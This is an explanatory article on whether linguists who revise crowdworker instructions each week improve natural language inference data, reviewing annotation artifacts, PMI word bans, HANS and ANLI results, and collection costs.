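# Linguists in the loop: an experiment in improving crowdsourced language-understanding data

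## Inference data and the clues that crowdworkers leave in it

In the late 2010s, much of the data for training and testing language-understanding systems came from crowdworkers, people who do short paid tasks online. Crowdworkers are quick and fairly cheap, but the sentences they write tend to share patterns, which specialists usually noticed only after collection had ended. Parrish, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Does Putting a Linguist in the Loop Improve NLU Data Collection?*, tested whether linguists could catch these patterns earlier by reading the examples as they came in and changing the instructions each week. The linguists' guidance made the data harder for models and reduced the clues that give away the answer, but models trained on the data did no better on test sets from other sources.

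The experiment used natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence, the hypothesis, must be true, may be true or must be false given another, the premise. In an example from Parrish and colleagues, the premise is "Jenny loves all animals". The hypothesis "Jenny loves cats" follows from it, so its label is entailment. "Jenny hates dogs" cannot be true if the premise is, so its label is contradiction. A hypothesis that may or may not be true is labeled neutral. The paper gives no neutral hypothesis for this premise, but "Jenny owns a cat" would be one.

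### Three hypotheses for every premise

Before 2015, NLI datasets were small. The best-known ones, from the Recognizing Textual Entailment challenges, had fewer than a thousand examples each. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which has 570,152 sentence pairs. About 2,500 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, wrote the hypotheses. A worker saw a photo's caption, but not the photo, and wrote three new captions: one that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one that was definitely false. Workers could use the caption and whatever they knew about the world, so the labels record what a sensible reader would infer rather than what strictly follows by logic.

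Suppose the premise says that a boat sank in the Pacific and the hypothesis says that a boat sank in the Atlantic. The pair is a contradiction if both sentences describe the same event, and neutral if they don't. The photos resolved this ambiguity because the reader can mostly assume that two captions of one photo describe a single scene.

About a tenth of the pairs went through validation, in which four more workers each chose a label. The majority label among these four and the original becomes the gold label. About 98% of the validated pairs had a majority label, and all five labels agreed on 58%.

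*A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) used the same method with different source text. Its Multi-Genre NLI corpus (MNLI) has 433,000 pairs, with premises from ten genres, including telephone conversations, travel guides, fiction and the 9/11 Commission report. Only five of the genres appear in the training data. The "matched" test set draws on those five and the "mismatched" test set draws on the rest, so researchers can measure how well a model handles unfamiliar kinds of text.

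Agreement in MNLI was about as high as in SNLI. But validation catches wrong labels, so it misses habits in how workers write. If a worker writes a contradiction by inserting "not", the label is still correct, and four other workers will confirm it.

### What the hypothesis gives away

In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) looked for such habits. They gave the name "annotation artifacts" to patterns left by the writing process that let a model guess the label without doing the task. They suggested that these patterns arise because workers settle on a few formulas to produce hypotheses quickly.

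One SNLI premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. For the entailment, the worker wrote more vaguely that there were "at least three people" there. For the neutral sentence, the worker added a purpose for the selling, "to help provide for her family". For the contradiction, the worker added a "not". Across the corpus, vague and general words were associated with entailment, purposes and causes with neutral, and negation with contradiction. Length was also a clue to the label, since the median neutral hypothesis had nine tokens (roughly, words), while 60% of entailed ones had seven or fewer.

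Some of the formulas may have come from the researchers themselves. SNLI's instructions used the caption "Two dogs are running through a field" and gave "There are animals outdoors" as an example of a true caption. "Animal" and "outdoors" were both among the five words most strongly associated with entailment in SNLI.

Gururangan and colleagues measured how much these habits revealed about the labels with a hypothesis-only test. They trained fastText, an off-the-shelf classifier that uses only which words and word pairs occur, on the hypotheses without their premises. Inference requires a premise, so the classifier should do no better than always picking the most common label. On SNLI, it got 67.0% right, against 34.3% for that baseline. On MNLI, it got 53.9% against 35.4% on the matched set, and 52.3% against 35.2% on the mismatched set.

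A high score on this test shows that the hypotheses carry information about the label, but not that a model given both sentences relies on that information. To investigate this, Gururangan and colleagues split each test set into the examples that fastText got right ("easy") and those it got wrong ("hard"). The best of three strong NLI models of the time scored 93.4% on the easy part of SNLI and 72.7% on the hard part. The gap suggests that the model relied on artifacts, though some of it could arise because sentences that a word-counting model misclassifies may be harder in general.

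NLI datasets other than SNLI and MNLI contain similar clues. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) ran the same kind of test on ten NLI datasets, and on six of them the hypothesis-only model clearly beat always guessing the most common label. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) still uses a hypothesis-only baseline, but with the pretrained language model ELECTRA instead of fastText.

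Gururangan and colleagues doubted that deleting the easy examples afterwards would solve the problem. If a researcher removes every contradiction that contains "no", the word remains mainly in neutral and entailed hypotheses and becomes a clue to those labels instead. They argued that the problem is the skewed mix of examples, not any single example. They suggested that future work might change the prompts or the training that workers receive, which is roughly what the experiment with linguists does.

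### Measuring the pull of a single word

Anyone who wants to tell workers which words to avoid needs a way to rank them. Gururangan and colleagues used pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more often a word appears with a label than chance would predict:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(\text{word}, \text{label}) = \log_2 \frac{p(\text{word}, \text{label})}{p(\text{word})\,p(\text{label})}$$

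The numerator is the share of hypotheses that have both the word and the label, and the denominator is what that share would be if the two were unrelated. A PMI of zero means no association. With base-2 logarithms, each additional bit means the pairing is twice as frequent relative to chance.

As an invented example, suppose "never" occurs in 100 of 3,000 hypotheses, 80 of those 100 are contradictions, and a third of all hypotheses are contradictions. Dividing the top and bottom of the PMI fraction by p(word) gives the share of hypotheses with "never" that are contradictions (0.8) over the share of all hypotheses that are contradictions (0.333). PMI is therefore log2(0.8/0.333), or about 1.26 bits, which means "never" appears in contradictions 2.4 times as often as it would by chance.

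Raw PMI overrates rare words. In the same invented dataset, a word that occurs three times, always in contradictions, has a PMI of log2(1/0.333), or about 1.58 bits, and outranks "never" even though it hardly matters. Gururangan and colleagues therefore added 100 to the raw counts before computing PMI. Adding 100 to each word's count under each label would lower the rare word to about 0.03 bits and "never" to about 0.43, so "never" would rank higher.

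### Shortcuts that need both sentences

The hypothesis-only test cannot detect a shortcut that depends on comparing the two sentences. The best-studied one is word overlap: if all the words of the hypothesis also occur in the premise, guess entailment. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built a challenge set called HANS to catch models that do this. A challenge set is a test set aimed at one particular shortcut. HANS covers three versions of the overlap shortcut, each narrower than the one before:

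- Lexical overlap: the hypothesis reuses words of the premise in any order. "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor".
- Subsequence: the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise. "The doctor near the actor danced" does not entail "The actor danced".
- Constituent: the hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise. "If the artist slept, the actor ran" does not entail "The artist slept".

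McCoy and colleagues used sentence templates to generate 10,000 examples for each version of the shortcut, which gives the right answer in only half of them. They tested four models trained on MNLI. All four nearly always answered "entailment", so they did very well on the half where the shortcut works but mostly scored under 10% on the other half, where random guessing would give 50%. Mechanical Turk workers averaged 76% on a sample of HANS, with about the same accuracy whether or not the right answer was entailment, so people also find the sentences tricky but don't share the models' strong bias toward "entailment".

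MNLI's training set has 2,158 cases that support the lexical overlap shortcut and only 261 that contradict it. In 133 of those 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, so a model could get those right by learning a second shortcut. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training data, most of the models did very well on HANS, which suggests that the data was a large part of the problem.

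Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) included a broader check in *GLUE*, a collection of nine language tasks. It is a diagnostic set of 1,100 hand-made NLI examples covering word meaning, sentence structure, logic, and knowledge of the world. To make a pair, they slightly edited a naturally occurring sentence, then labelled the pair in both directions. For instance, "I have never seen a hummingbird" entails "I have never seen a hummingbird not flying", but the reverse pair is neutral. Hypothesis-only classifiers trained on SNLI and MNLI scored 32.7% and 36.4% on the set, below the 42% they would get by always guessing "entailment". Wang and colleagues meant the set for comparing models and analysing errors, and did not expect scores on it to predict performance in real applications.

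### Attempts at better data, up to 2020

One way to stop workers from writing easy examples is to make them compete with a model. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) gave each worker a short passage and a target label and asked for a hypothesis that the current model would get wrong. Other people then checked that the intended label was right. After each round, the researchers trained a stronger model on the new examples and repeated the process. Three rounds produced the ANLI dataset, with 162,865 training examples and 3,200 test examples, all of which had fooled a model. Hypothesis-only models trained on SNLI and MNLI scored at or below chance (33%) on ANLI. But one trained on ANLI itself still reached 51.0% on the first round's test set and just over 40% on the other two, so the workers had left some new clues.

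Nobody had checked, however, whether MNLI's writing task was a good design. *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection* (Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues, 2020) compared it with four alternative protocols. A protocol is the full set of instructions, pay rules and checks under which workers produce data. Nineteen professional annotators wrote 8,500 training examples under each protocol, with premises from Wikipedia. The researchers were mainly interested in transfer, the improvement a model often shows on another language task after first training on NLI. They started with RoBERTa, a language model already trained on large amounts of plain text. They trained a separate copy on each dataset, then trained and scored it on SuperGLUE, a benchmark of eight harder tasks.

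| Protocol | What the annotator worked from | Hypothesis-only accuracy | SuperGLUE average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | A premise and three empty boxes | 57.9% | 72.2 |
| Paragraph | A whole paragraph as premise | 48.3% | 70.3 |
| Edit premise | Boxes already holding a copy of the premise | 40.4% | 69.6 |
| Edit other | Boxes already holding a similar sentence | 45.1% | 70.3 |
| Contrast | A second premise for which the label must not hold | 56.9% (two labels only) | 69.2 |

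RoBERTa averaged 67.3 without any NLI training, so all five datasets helped. The baseline helped most, and the top of the ranking was the same for a second model, XLNet. In the baseline data, 231 of the 255 hypotheses with "never" were contradictions, and having annotators edit a copy of the premise largely removed that link. But reducing artifacts didn't make the data better for training, even though the annotators worked through the protocols in sequence and had received more feedback by the later ones, which should if anything have favoured the alternatives. Bowman and colleagues concluded that the open-ended prompt encourages a kind of creativity that is good for training, and that the artifacts are a tolerable side effect.

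Vania, Chen and Bowman (2020), in *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples*, removed the writing step by pairing sentences automatically and paying workers only to label the pairs. One method searched news text and Wikipedia for similar sentences. The other took matching Wikipedia sentences in two languages and machine-translated the foreign one into English. Labelling is cheaper than writing, so the same budget bought about twice as many examples.

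The automatically paired data was still worse for training. Training first on the human-written sets changed RoBERTa's average score on five SuperGLUE tasks by +0.3 and −0.5 points, while training first on the automatic sets lowered it by 3.7 to 5.3. This conclusion depends mainly on RoBERTa, because all the sets helped BERT, an older model, slightly and about equally. In the automatic pairs, negation was less strongly linked to contradiction, but word overlap was a much stronger clue to the label. In the news pairs found by similarity search, premise and hypothesis shared 47% of their vocabulary when the label was entailment and 22% when it was contradiction, compared with 24% and 18% in the human-written news pairs.

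In most of this work the researchers fixed the task in advance and examined the artifacts at the end. Bowman and colleagues did give their annotators regular feedback and discourage systematic patterns, but they did so under all five protocols, so their comparison doesn't show what the feedback achieved. The nearest precedent was *OCNLI* (Hu, Richardson and colleagues, 2020), a Chinese dataset for which 145 language students wrote about 56,000 pairs. When the researchers asked for three hypotheses per label instead of one, negation words became a strong clue to contradiction, so they rewrote the instructions. One version promised a bonus for varied hypotheses and for contradictions without negation. Another allowed a negation word in only one of every three contradictions and cut the pay of writers who broke the rule.

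That revision came between batches and was aimed mostly at one habit. No one had yet asked experts to read each round of data during collection, change the task in response to whatever they found, and compare the results with those of a similar group that got no such guidance.

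## How the linguists intervened, week by week, and what it cost

Parrish and colleagues ran three protocols side by side for five weeks. Workers in the Baseline protocol did MNLI's writing task with no guidance from linguists. Workers in the linguist-in-the-loop protocol (LitL) did the same task in the first week, then wrote under constraints that the linguists revised every week. The third protocol, LitL Chat, had the same constraints plus a chatroom where workers could talk to the linguists. Each worker took part in only one protocol. All three groups got new tasks, emails and bonuses at the same times.

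### Recruitment and pay

The researchers recruited Mechanical Turk workers in the United States who had more than 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 98%. Candidates took a pre-test in which they read a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label. To show that they could follow more complicated instructions, they also wrote an entailed sentence containing a conjunction and a neutral sentence that reused no words from the premise.

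Of the 155 people who took the pre-test, 145 wanted more work of this kind. The researchers read their answers and rejected 24, many for not following instructions. They rated the other 121 on a four-point skill scale and divided them among the protocols so that the groups had similar ratings.

The assignment was not fully random. Amazon's terms forbid requiring workers to sign up for an outside service, so the three people who declined to use a chatroom had to go into Baseline or LitL. This probably made little difference, because two of them left after the first round and many others in those groups had been willing to chat. Attrition is a larger concern, because the researchers had matched the groups before 22 of the 121 workers dropped out. The remaining 99 contributed data (37 in Baseline, 30 in LitL and 32 in LitL Chat).

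Workers were paid per "HIT" (Human Intelligence Task), Mechanical Turk's unit of work. Here, one writing HIT was one premise and three hypotheses. The base pay was $1.00 in the first round and rose by five cents each round, to keep people for all five weeks. There were several bonuses on top:

- 10% of base pay for reaching 10, 50 and 100 HITs in a round
- $5 per round for workers who did more than 25 HITs and had at least 95% of their labels confirmed by other workers
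- $20 after the last round

The researchers estimate that a careful worker who completed 70 HITs a round would earn $81 in the first round (about $16 an hour) and $95 in the fifth (about $19 an hour). They cite median earnings on the platform of about $2 an hour.

Anyone repeating the experiment would have to recruit workers elsewhere, because Mechanical Turk closed permanently on September 30, 2026, according to Amazon's *FAQs*. The code and data from Parrish and colleagues are still available in New York University's archive.

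### A week of collection

Each round lasted a week and used 1,167 new premises, which gave 3,501 examples per protocol. The premises came from the part of MNLI that draws on *Slate*, an online magazine. After the first round, the researchers dropped premises shorter than six tokens, because workers had found many of them incomplete or nonsensical.

Once the writing was done, workers validated 500 examples from their own protocol. Four people labelled each one, as in SNLI, and the researchers threw out any example without a majority label. They used the validated examples for testing and the other 3,000 or so for training. Workers risked disqualification if their own labels were confirmed less than 70% of the time, or if they disagreed with the gold label too often when judging other people's sentences. The researchers removed eight workers over the five weeks: three from Baseline, three from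 LitL and two from LitL Chat.

Five of the paper's authors, all with graduate training in English syntax and semantics, then looked for problems in the new data. They had several sources of evidence:

- They trained RoBERTa on all the data collected so far and tested it on HANS and the GLUE diagnostic set, to see which kinds of reasoning it got wrong.
- They ran the hypothesis-only test with the same model.
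- They computed the PMI between every word and every label, and compared the lengths of the hypotheses.
- They read the examples.

Length never differed by label or protocol, so the linguists never added a constraint based on it. When they read the examples from the first round, they noticed that most hypotheses relied only on what the premise stated, so in the second round they encouraged workers to use background knowledge.

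The researchers waited until collection was over to test on ANLI and the mismatched part of MNLI, so that they could not tune their advice to those test sets. This precaution did not cover HANS and the GLUE diagnostics, which they consulted every week.

### Banned words

From the second round on, every writing HIT in LitL and LitL Chat came with a list of forbidden words for each label. The linguists chose words with high PMI. By the fifth round, the lists were:

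| Label | Words the hypothesis must not contain |
| --- | --- |
| Entailment | there, can, may, might, some, people |
| Neutral | often, several, many, most, some, other, will |
| Contradiction | any, never, no, nothing, not/n't, only, always, all |

Parrish and colleagues added five to seven words after each round. The final lists have 21 entries, about what four rounds would produce if five to seven was the total across all three labels.

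The ban was an instruction, and some sentences that broke it still got into the data. The published paper prints a random sample of validated examples from the fifth round, including 30 hypotheses from the two linguist protocols. Three of the 30 contain a word banned for their label, including the entailment "There have been other new features."

Workers could also comply by switching to a near-synonym. Given a premise about tough times for reviewers, a LitL worker wrote the contradiction "Reviewers have rarely had it so easy". "Rarely" is close in meaning to the banned "never", and if enough workers made the same switch, "rarely" would become a new clue. Weekly revision helps because a word that becomes popular in one round will show up in the next PMI list.

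Forbidding "no" in new contradictions could also turn the word into a clue to the other two labels, as Gururangan and colleagues expected deletion to do. In this experiment, the training data still included the first round's unrestricted sentences, which would have partly offset this effect.

### Challenge options

Many of the habits that the linguists noticed concerned grammar or reasoning rather than single words, so banning words would not address them. For these habits, the linguists wrote 12 challenge options. Each HIT offered one at random, and workers could use it for any of the three sentences. The options were voluntary because some of them don't work with some premises.

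The second round had seven options, the third and fourth had four each, and the fifth had three. Several options appeared in two rounds. Six options concerned word choice, three grammar and three knowledge of the world. The table shows four of them, with the share of offers that workers accepted.

| Option | What the hypothesis had to do | Example | LitL | LitL Chat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
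| Banned word in a different label | Use a word that is banned for another label | "Inflation is supposed to be a deadly poison, not a useful medicine." → "Inflation is not supposed to be a useful medicine." (entailment) | 43.7% | 27.7% |
| Background knowledge | Rely on a fact that the premise leaves unstated | "In both Britain and America, the term covers nearly everybody." → "The term generally applied to countries in two opposite sides of the world." (entailment) | 32.9% | 15.9% |
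| No overlap | Reuse no nouns, verbs, adjectives or adverbs from the premise | "and she doesn't floss while driving." → "The woman has an automated car." (neutral) | 29.2% | 22.3% |
| All overlap | Use only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs from the premise | "News argues that volunteers aren't doing much good." (entailment; the premise is the same sentence, but with "most of America's 93 million volunteers" in place of "volunteers") | 21.8% | 30.4% |

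The two overlap options, introduced in the fourth round, relate to the word-overlap shortcut that HANS tests. An entailment with no shared words is evidence against that shortcut, and so is a contradiction made entirely of shared words, but the entailment in the last row of the table fits it. Because workers could use either option with any label, the effect depended on which sentences they chose.

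Workers earned a bonus of $0.05 to $0.10 for each sentence where they indicated that they had tried to meet the constraint, depending on how hard the linguists thought it was to meet. In the fifth round, for instance, the bonus for trying to avoid overlap was $0.10 for an entailment and $0.05 for each of the other two labels. During validation, other workers judged whether the sentence met the constraint, and the linguists wrote to anyone who failed this check more than half the time to explain what was going wrong.

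Workers attempted 28.6% of the challenges they were offered in LitL and 21.2% in LitL Chat. With about 14,000 sentences per protocol after the first round, that is roughly 4,000 attempts in LitL and 3,000 in LitL Chat, so workers wrote more than three-quarters of each dataset without attempting a challenge.

Parrish and colleagues report that workers took up abstract options, such as background knowledge, less often than concrete ones. This fits LitL Chat fairly well. Temporal reasoning, which required a hypothesis to mention two points in time, had the lowest rate there (10.0%), and background knowledge was fourth from the bottom. It doesn't fit LitL, where workers chose background knowledge more often than average and the least popular option was all overlap, a very concrete instruction.

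The LitL figures fit better with when each option was introduced. The seven options introduced in the second round had an average attempt rate of 35%, compared with 24% for the five introduced later. Workers may have tired of the extra effort, or the later options may have been harder. In LitL Chat the two averages were close, at 22% and 20%.

Parrish and colleagues suggest that the overall rate may have been lower in LitL Chat because workers there were choosier about which sentences suited a challenge. In the fourth and fifth rounds, LitL Chat's attempts did pass the validators' check more often than LitL's.

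In an exit survey, over half of the workers in the two linguist groups said they would have attempted more challenges for more money, but nobody tested this by raising the bonus. The researchers advise others to offer a bonus of at least 15% of base pay. Their own bonuses were already 14% to 27% of the average base pay for a single sentence (about 37 cents), so the advice only makes sense as a raise if "base pay" means the pay for a whole HIT, which would put the minimum bonus at about 17 cents per challenge.

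The constraints don't seem to have made the work unpleasant. About 85% of LitL workers and 88% of LitL Chat workers rated the task as more enjoyable than typical Mechanical Turk work, compared with 68% in Baseline. All three groups gave the task similar difficulty ratings.

### The chatroom

LitL Chat's chatroom was on Slack, a workplace messaging service. Workers could ask the linguists about anything confusing, and they mostly asked whether a strategy would count as meeting a constraint. They usually got feedback on their errors by direct message, while LitL workers got it by email. At the start of the third, fourth and fifth rounds, the linguists also posted creative examples from an earlier round, with a short comment on each.

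The researchers paid people $1.50 for any participation in it and $10 for active participation. Even so, only about half of the group took part. The number of active users fell from 23 in the first round to 16 in the fourth, and the number of messages fell from about 215 to 162. Participation fell further in the fifth round, but that week included Thanksgiving. Messages per active user stayed at nine or ten, so the total fell because people stopped taking part. Some may have stopped because they had learned the task and no longer had questions.

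Low participation makes it harder to detect any benefit from the chatroom. But the people who used it completed many HITs, so Parrish and colleagues argue that a reliable effect on their writing should still have shown up in the data. They suspect that such low participation is typical of platforms built around very small tasks.

### What the supervision cost

Base pay averaged $1.10 per HIT over the five rounds, or $0.367 per example. Challenge bonuses added 4.1%, or about 1.5 cents per example. The linguists' time cost far more. For Baseline, an expert spent one hour a week checking that the tasks were being completed. Analysing the data and revising the constraints took 10 to 12 hours a week, and the chatroom took another 8 to 10.

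Parrish and colleagues value an expert's time at $40 an hour. They put the cost per example at $0.378 for Baseline, with LitL 31.2% higher and LitL Chat 58.5% higher. They don't print the calculation, but dividing each week's expert cost by 3,500 examples reproduces their totals if LitL took 10 hours a week and LitL Chat took 19:

| Cost per example | Baseline | LitL | LitL Chat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
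| Base pay | $0.367 | $0.367 | $0.367 |
| Challenge bonuses | none | $0.015 | $0.015 |
| Expert time | $0.011 (1 hour) | $0.114 (10 hours) | $0.217 (19 hours) |
| Total | $0.378 | $0.496 | $0.599 |
| Increase over Baseline | | 31.2% | 58.5% |

Ten hours is the low end of the reported range for LitL. At 12 hours, the increase would be about 37%.

These totals also leave out some costs that all three protocols shared, such as milestone bonuses and the platform's commission. Amazon's *Pricing* lists a fee of 20% on pay and bonuses. Including this fee would raise the price of every example but lower LitL's relative increase to about 27%, because the fee applies to the workers' pay but not to the linguists' time.

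Dataset size matters much more. If each weekly round had produced 35,000 examples instead of 3,500 with the same number of expert hours, the linguists' $400 a week would have come to 1.1 cents per example in LitL, and the single expert hour in Baseline to 0.1 cents. LitL would have cost $0.393 per example and Baseline $0.368, a difference of about 7%. More than half of that difference would have come from challenge bonuses, which grow with the data.

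It is reasonable to assume fixed hours for some of the work. PMI lists and model tests take an expert about as long for a large dataset as for a small one, and linguists can read a sample. But ten times as much data would probably need many more workers, who would need more individual feedback. This is even more true of the chatroom, where experts spent most of their time talking to people.

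## How the three datasets were tested and what the tests showed

Parrish and colleagues tested the data mainly by training the same model, RoBERTa-large, on each group's examples and comparing the scores. After each round, they trained it on everything a group had written so far, about 3,000 examples in the first round and 15,000 in the fifth. They repeated most tests with an "MNLI-first" model, a copy of RoBERTa-large that they had trained on MNLI before the new data.

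To see how much a result depended on particular workers, the researchers sorted the training data by worker and retrained the model ten times, leaving out a different tenth of the data each time. This shows roughly how the result changes when one or a few workers' writing is missing, but not how it would change with thirty new workers. Each protocol had only one group of workers, so if one group wrote harder sentences than another, the difference would look like an effect of the protocol.

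### Label quality

Validators confirmed 93.7% of the labels in Baseline, 89.76% in LitL and 91.36% in LitL Chat. Parrish and colleagues also computed Krippendorff's alpha, which measures how far people agree beyond what chance would produce:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected from random labels. Alpha was 0.709 in Baseline, 0.655 in LitL and 0.640 in LitL Chat. Workers therefore disagreed 29% as much as random labels would in Baseline, and about 35% as much in the other two groups.

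The paper calls all three values "substantial agreement". That label probably comes from a scale for kappa, a related statistic that Parrish and colleagues used in their April 2021 preprint. On that scale, which *Bifactor exploratory structural equation modeling* sets out, 0.61 to 0.80 is substantial. On a stricter scale for alpha, in *Annotated tweet data of mixed Wolof-French for detecting obnoxious messages*, 0.68 to 0.79 is moderate and lower values are low, which would put Baseline a band above both linguist groups. These bands are only conventions, and the drop from Baseline matters more than which band each value falls in.

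Parrish and colleagues suggest that agreement fell because the constraints produced more challenging sentences. This is plausible, but workers validated only sentences from their own group, so the groups differed in their validators as well as their sentences. From the second round on, validators in the linguist groups also had to decide whether each sentence met a challenge constraint, which may have made them less careful about the label.

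### Harder for models

RoBERTa scored about five points lower when the researchers trained and tested it on data from the linguist groups than when they used Baseline data. The gap appeared in the second round, when the constraints began. Both the training data and the test data differed in this comparison, so the lower score could mean that the test examples were harder or that the model learned less from the training examples.

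A cleaner comparison uses one model for all three test sets. The researchers trained RoBERTa-large on MNLI alone and scored it on each group's validated examples. The published version shows the results as a graph, and the preprint gives the figures, each an average over ten training runs:

| Test examples | Baseline | LitL | LitL Chat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First round only | 84% | 82% | 86% |
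| All five rounds | 87% | 82% | 84% |
| Change | +3 | 0 | −2 |
| Change relative to Baseline | | −3 | −5 |

LitL produced the hardest data by the final scores, but its examples were already two points harder than Baseline's in the first round, when all three groups had the same instructions. LitL Chat's data changed more, going from two points easier than Baseline's to three points harder.

Baseline's data became easier, which accounts for all of LitL's relative change and three of LitL Chat's five points. One possible reason is that Baseline workers came to rely on formulas, while the weekly changes kept the other groups from doing so. The paper doesn't test this explanation.

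The first-round scores come from about 500 examples per group. A rough calculation puts the standard error of each group's change relative to Baseline at about two points, so LitL's three-point shift could be chance, while LitL Chat's five-point shift is less likely to be. Averaging the two linguist groups gives a fairer comparison. Their average and Baseline both started at 84%, but the linguist groups finished at 83% and Baseline at 87%, a relative shift of about twice its standard error. The real uncertainty is larger, because the calculation treats every example as independent and sentences by the same worker resemble each other.

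### Difficult or ambiguous?

A test set is most useful when it is hard for models but easy for people. If people disagree about the answers, a model may lose points for giving a reasonable minority answer.

This is common in NLI. *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (2020) introduced ChaosNLI, a sample of existing examples with 100 new human labels each. Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues used these labels in *Lost in Inference* (2024) and found that models were more accurate where people agreed more. They also read 40 cases where the language model Llama 3.1 405B gave a different label from MNLI's, and found at least some ambiguity in every one. In one case, 31 of the 100 annotators chose the same label as the model. Readers disagree partly because they can't tell whether the two sentences refer to the same thing, as with the two sunken boats. *On Reference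 (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference* (2025) links this kind of ambiguity to shifts in the majority label.

Parrish and colleagues argue that noise is unlikely to explain the lower scores, because the test examples had passed validation. But an example needs only three of its five labels to agree to pass. The share of labels that validators confirmed was 3.9 percentage points lower in LitL than in Baseline, which is not much smaller than the five-point gap in model accuracy. The two figures measure different things, so one can't be subtracted from the other, but contested labels could account for a good part of the accuracy gap.

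The researchers did not measure human accuracy separately. They could have done so by asking new people to label the test examples and scoring their answers against the gold labels. If these people did equally well on all three datasets while the model did worse on the linguists' data, the extra difficulty would be the useful kind. A simpler check would be to compare the model's scores only on examples where all five labels agreed.

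### Fewer clues in the hypotheses

In the hypothesis-only test, accuracy rose in every group as the training data grew, but less in the linguist groups. Parrish and colleagues used a two-way analysis of variance to test whether the change between the first and fifth rounds differed between protocols. The p-value was 0.049, meaning a difference at least this large would arise about 5% of the time if the protocols had no effect. With the MNLI-first model, accuracy rose in Baseline and stayed roughly level in the linguist groups, and the p-value was below 0.001. All the scores remained above chance, so every dataset still contained artifacts.

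The result for the MNLI-first model is the stronger evidence. A p-value of 0.049 barely passes the usual threshold of 0.05, and it would not be significant after correcting for the number of tests in the paper. The paper also doesn't specify what counted as an observation in these analyses. If each observation was one of the ten retrained models, the p-values overstate how much the experiment reveals about the protocols, because any two of those models shared eight-ninths of their training data and all ten were trained on examples from the same workers.

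The average PMI between words and labels also fell over the rounds in both linguist groups, while it rose in Baseline (p = 0.022). The fall is weak evidence of a broader improvement, because the linguists used PMI to choose which words to ban, and banning the words with the highest PMI is almost bound to lower the average if workers mostly obey. The hypothesis-only test is more informative, because a model could still have learned any near-synonyms or stock phrases that replaced the banned words.

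PMI for single words also misses clues that depend on both sentences. *UNMASK* (2026), a study of ways to find shortcuts, gives the ratio of the two sentences' lengths as an example. Parrish and colleagues checked for one such clue by training a linear model to guess the label using only the share of the hypothesis's words that also appear in the premise. The model did better than always guessing the most common label, by 9.52 points in Baseline, 8.06 in LitL and 6.88 in LitL Chat.

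The linguist groups therefore had a slightly weaker overlap clue, but the paper reports no significance test and no first-round figures for comparison. If the scores come from the roughly 2,500 validated examples per group, the standard error of the difference between two groups is about 1.4 points. LitL's 1.5-point advantage could then easily be due to chance, and LitL Chat's 2.6-point advantage would be borderline. A large effect was unlikely because the linguists introduced the overlap options only in the fourth round and most workers ignored them.

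### Gains on HANS

On the half of HANS where the word-overlap shortcuts fail, models trained on the linguists' data did better than Baseline in the fourth and fifth rounds for two of the three shortcuts, lexical overlap and subsequence. The gains looked larger for RoBERTa trained only on the new data, but its scores varied too much for the difference to be significant. For the MNLI-first model, the p-values were 0.0147 for lexical overlap and 0.0119 for subsequence, after a Bonferroni correction that multiplied each by seven, the number of tests.

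On the other half of HANS, where "entailment" is the right answer, RoBERTa's median accuracy stayed at 90% or above in every round, and the MNLI-first model scored close to 100%, so the models had not simply become more reluctant to answer "entailment".

For the third shortcut, constituent, the preprint reports that the MNLI-first model did worse with either linguist group's data than with Baseline's. The published version leaves this out and describes the constituent results as too noisy to interpret. The scores did vary more, but the corrected p-value for this loss, 0.0126, is as small as those for the two gains, so it would be inconsistent to treat the gains as firm and dismiss the loss.

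HANS scores can vary widely between training runs. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of BERT on MNLI, changing only the initial weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples. All 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary MNLI examples, but their scores ranged from 5% to 55% on HANS examples where the lexical overlap shortcut fails. Retraining ten times, as Parrish and colleagues did, makes the averages steadier but still leaves them quite uncertain.

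The gains appeared in the same round as the overlap options, which supports the view that the constraints caused them. But the linguists consulted HANS every week and then paid workers to write examples relevant to the weakness it measures. The results show that experts can find a known weakness and reduce it during collection, but improvement on a test that guided the instructions is little evidence of better language understanding in general.

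The linguists also consulted the GLUE diagnostic set every week and found no significant differences in any category. The set has 1,100 examples spread over four categories, so a small improvement could easily go undetected.

### No gain on data from elsewhere

The researchers held back two test sets, MNLI-mismatched and ANLI, until the end. Models trained on the linguists' data did no better on either than models trained on Baseline data. The result was the same for the MNLI-first model and in separate scores for six types of reasoning in ANLI.

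The paper's preprint concludes that there is "no more general benefit" beyond the weaknesses the linguists targeted, while the published version says only that the researchers observed no increase in out-of-domain accuracy. The published wording fits the evidence better, because the experiment had little chance of detecting a moderate benefit.

ANLI was far too hard for models trained in this way. In two of its three rounds, workers had to fool a version of RoBERTa. When Nie and colleagues trained RoBERTa on the roughly one million ordinary examples in SNLI and MNLI, it scored 31.1% on ANLI, below the 33% expected from random guessing. In the linguist experiment, models trained on at most 15,000 examples also scored near chance, and it is almost impossible to tell from such low scores which training data is better. Current models do far better. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and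 Chatzikyriakidis, 2026), Grok 4.7 averaged 77.9% on a sample of ANLI, and Qwen3.8-27B averaged 75.2% on the full test sets.

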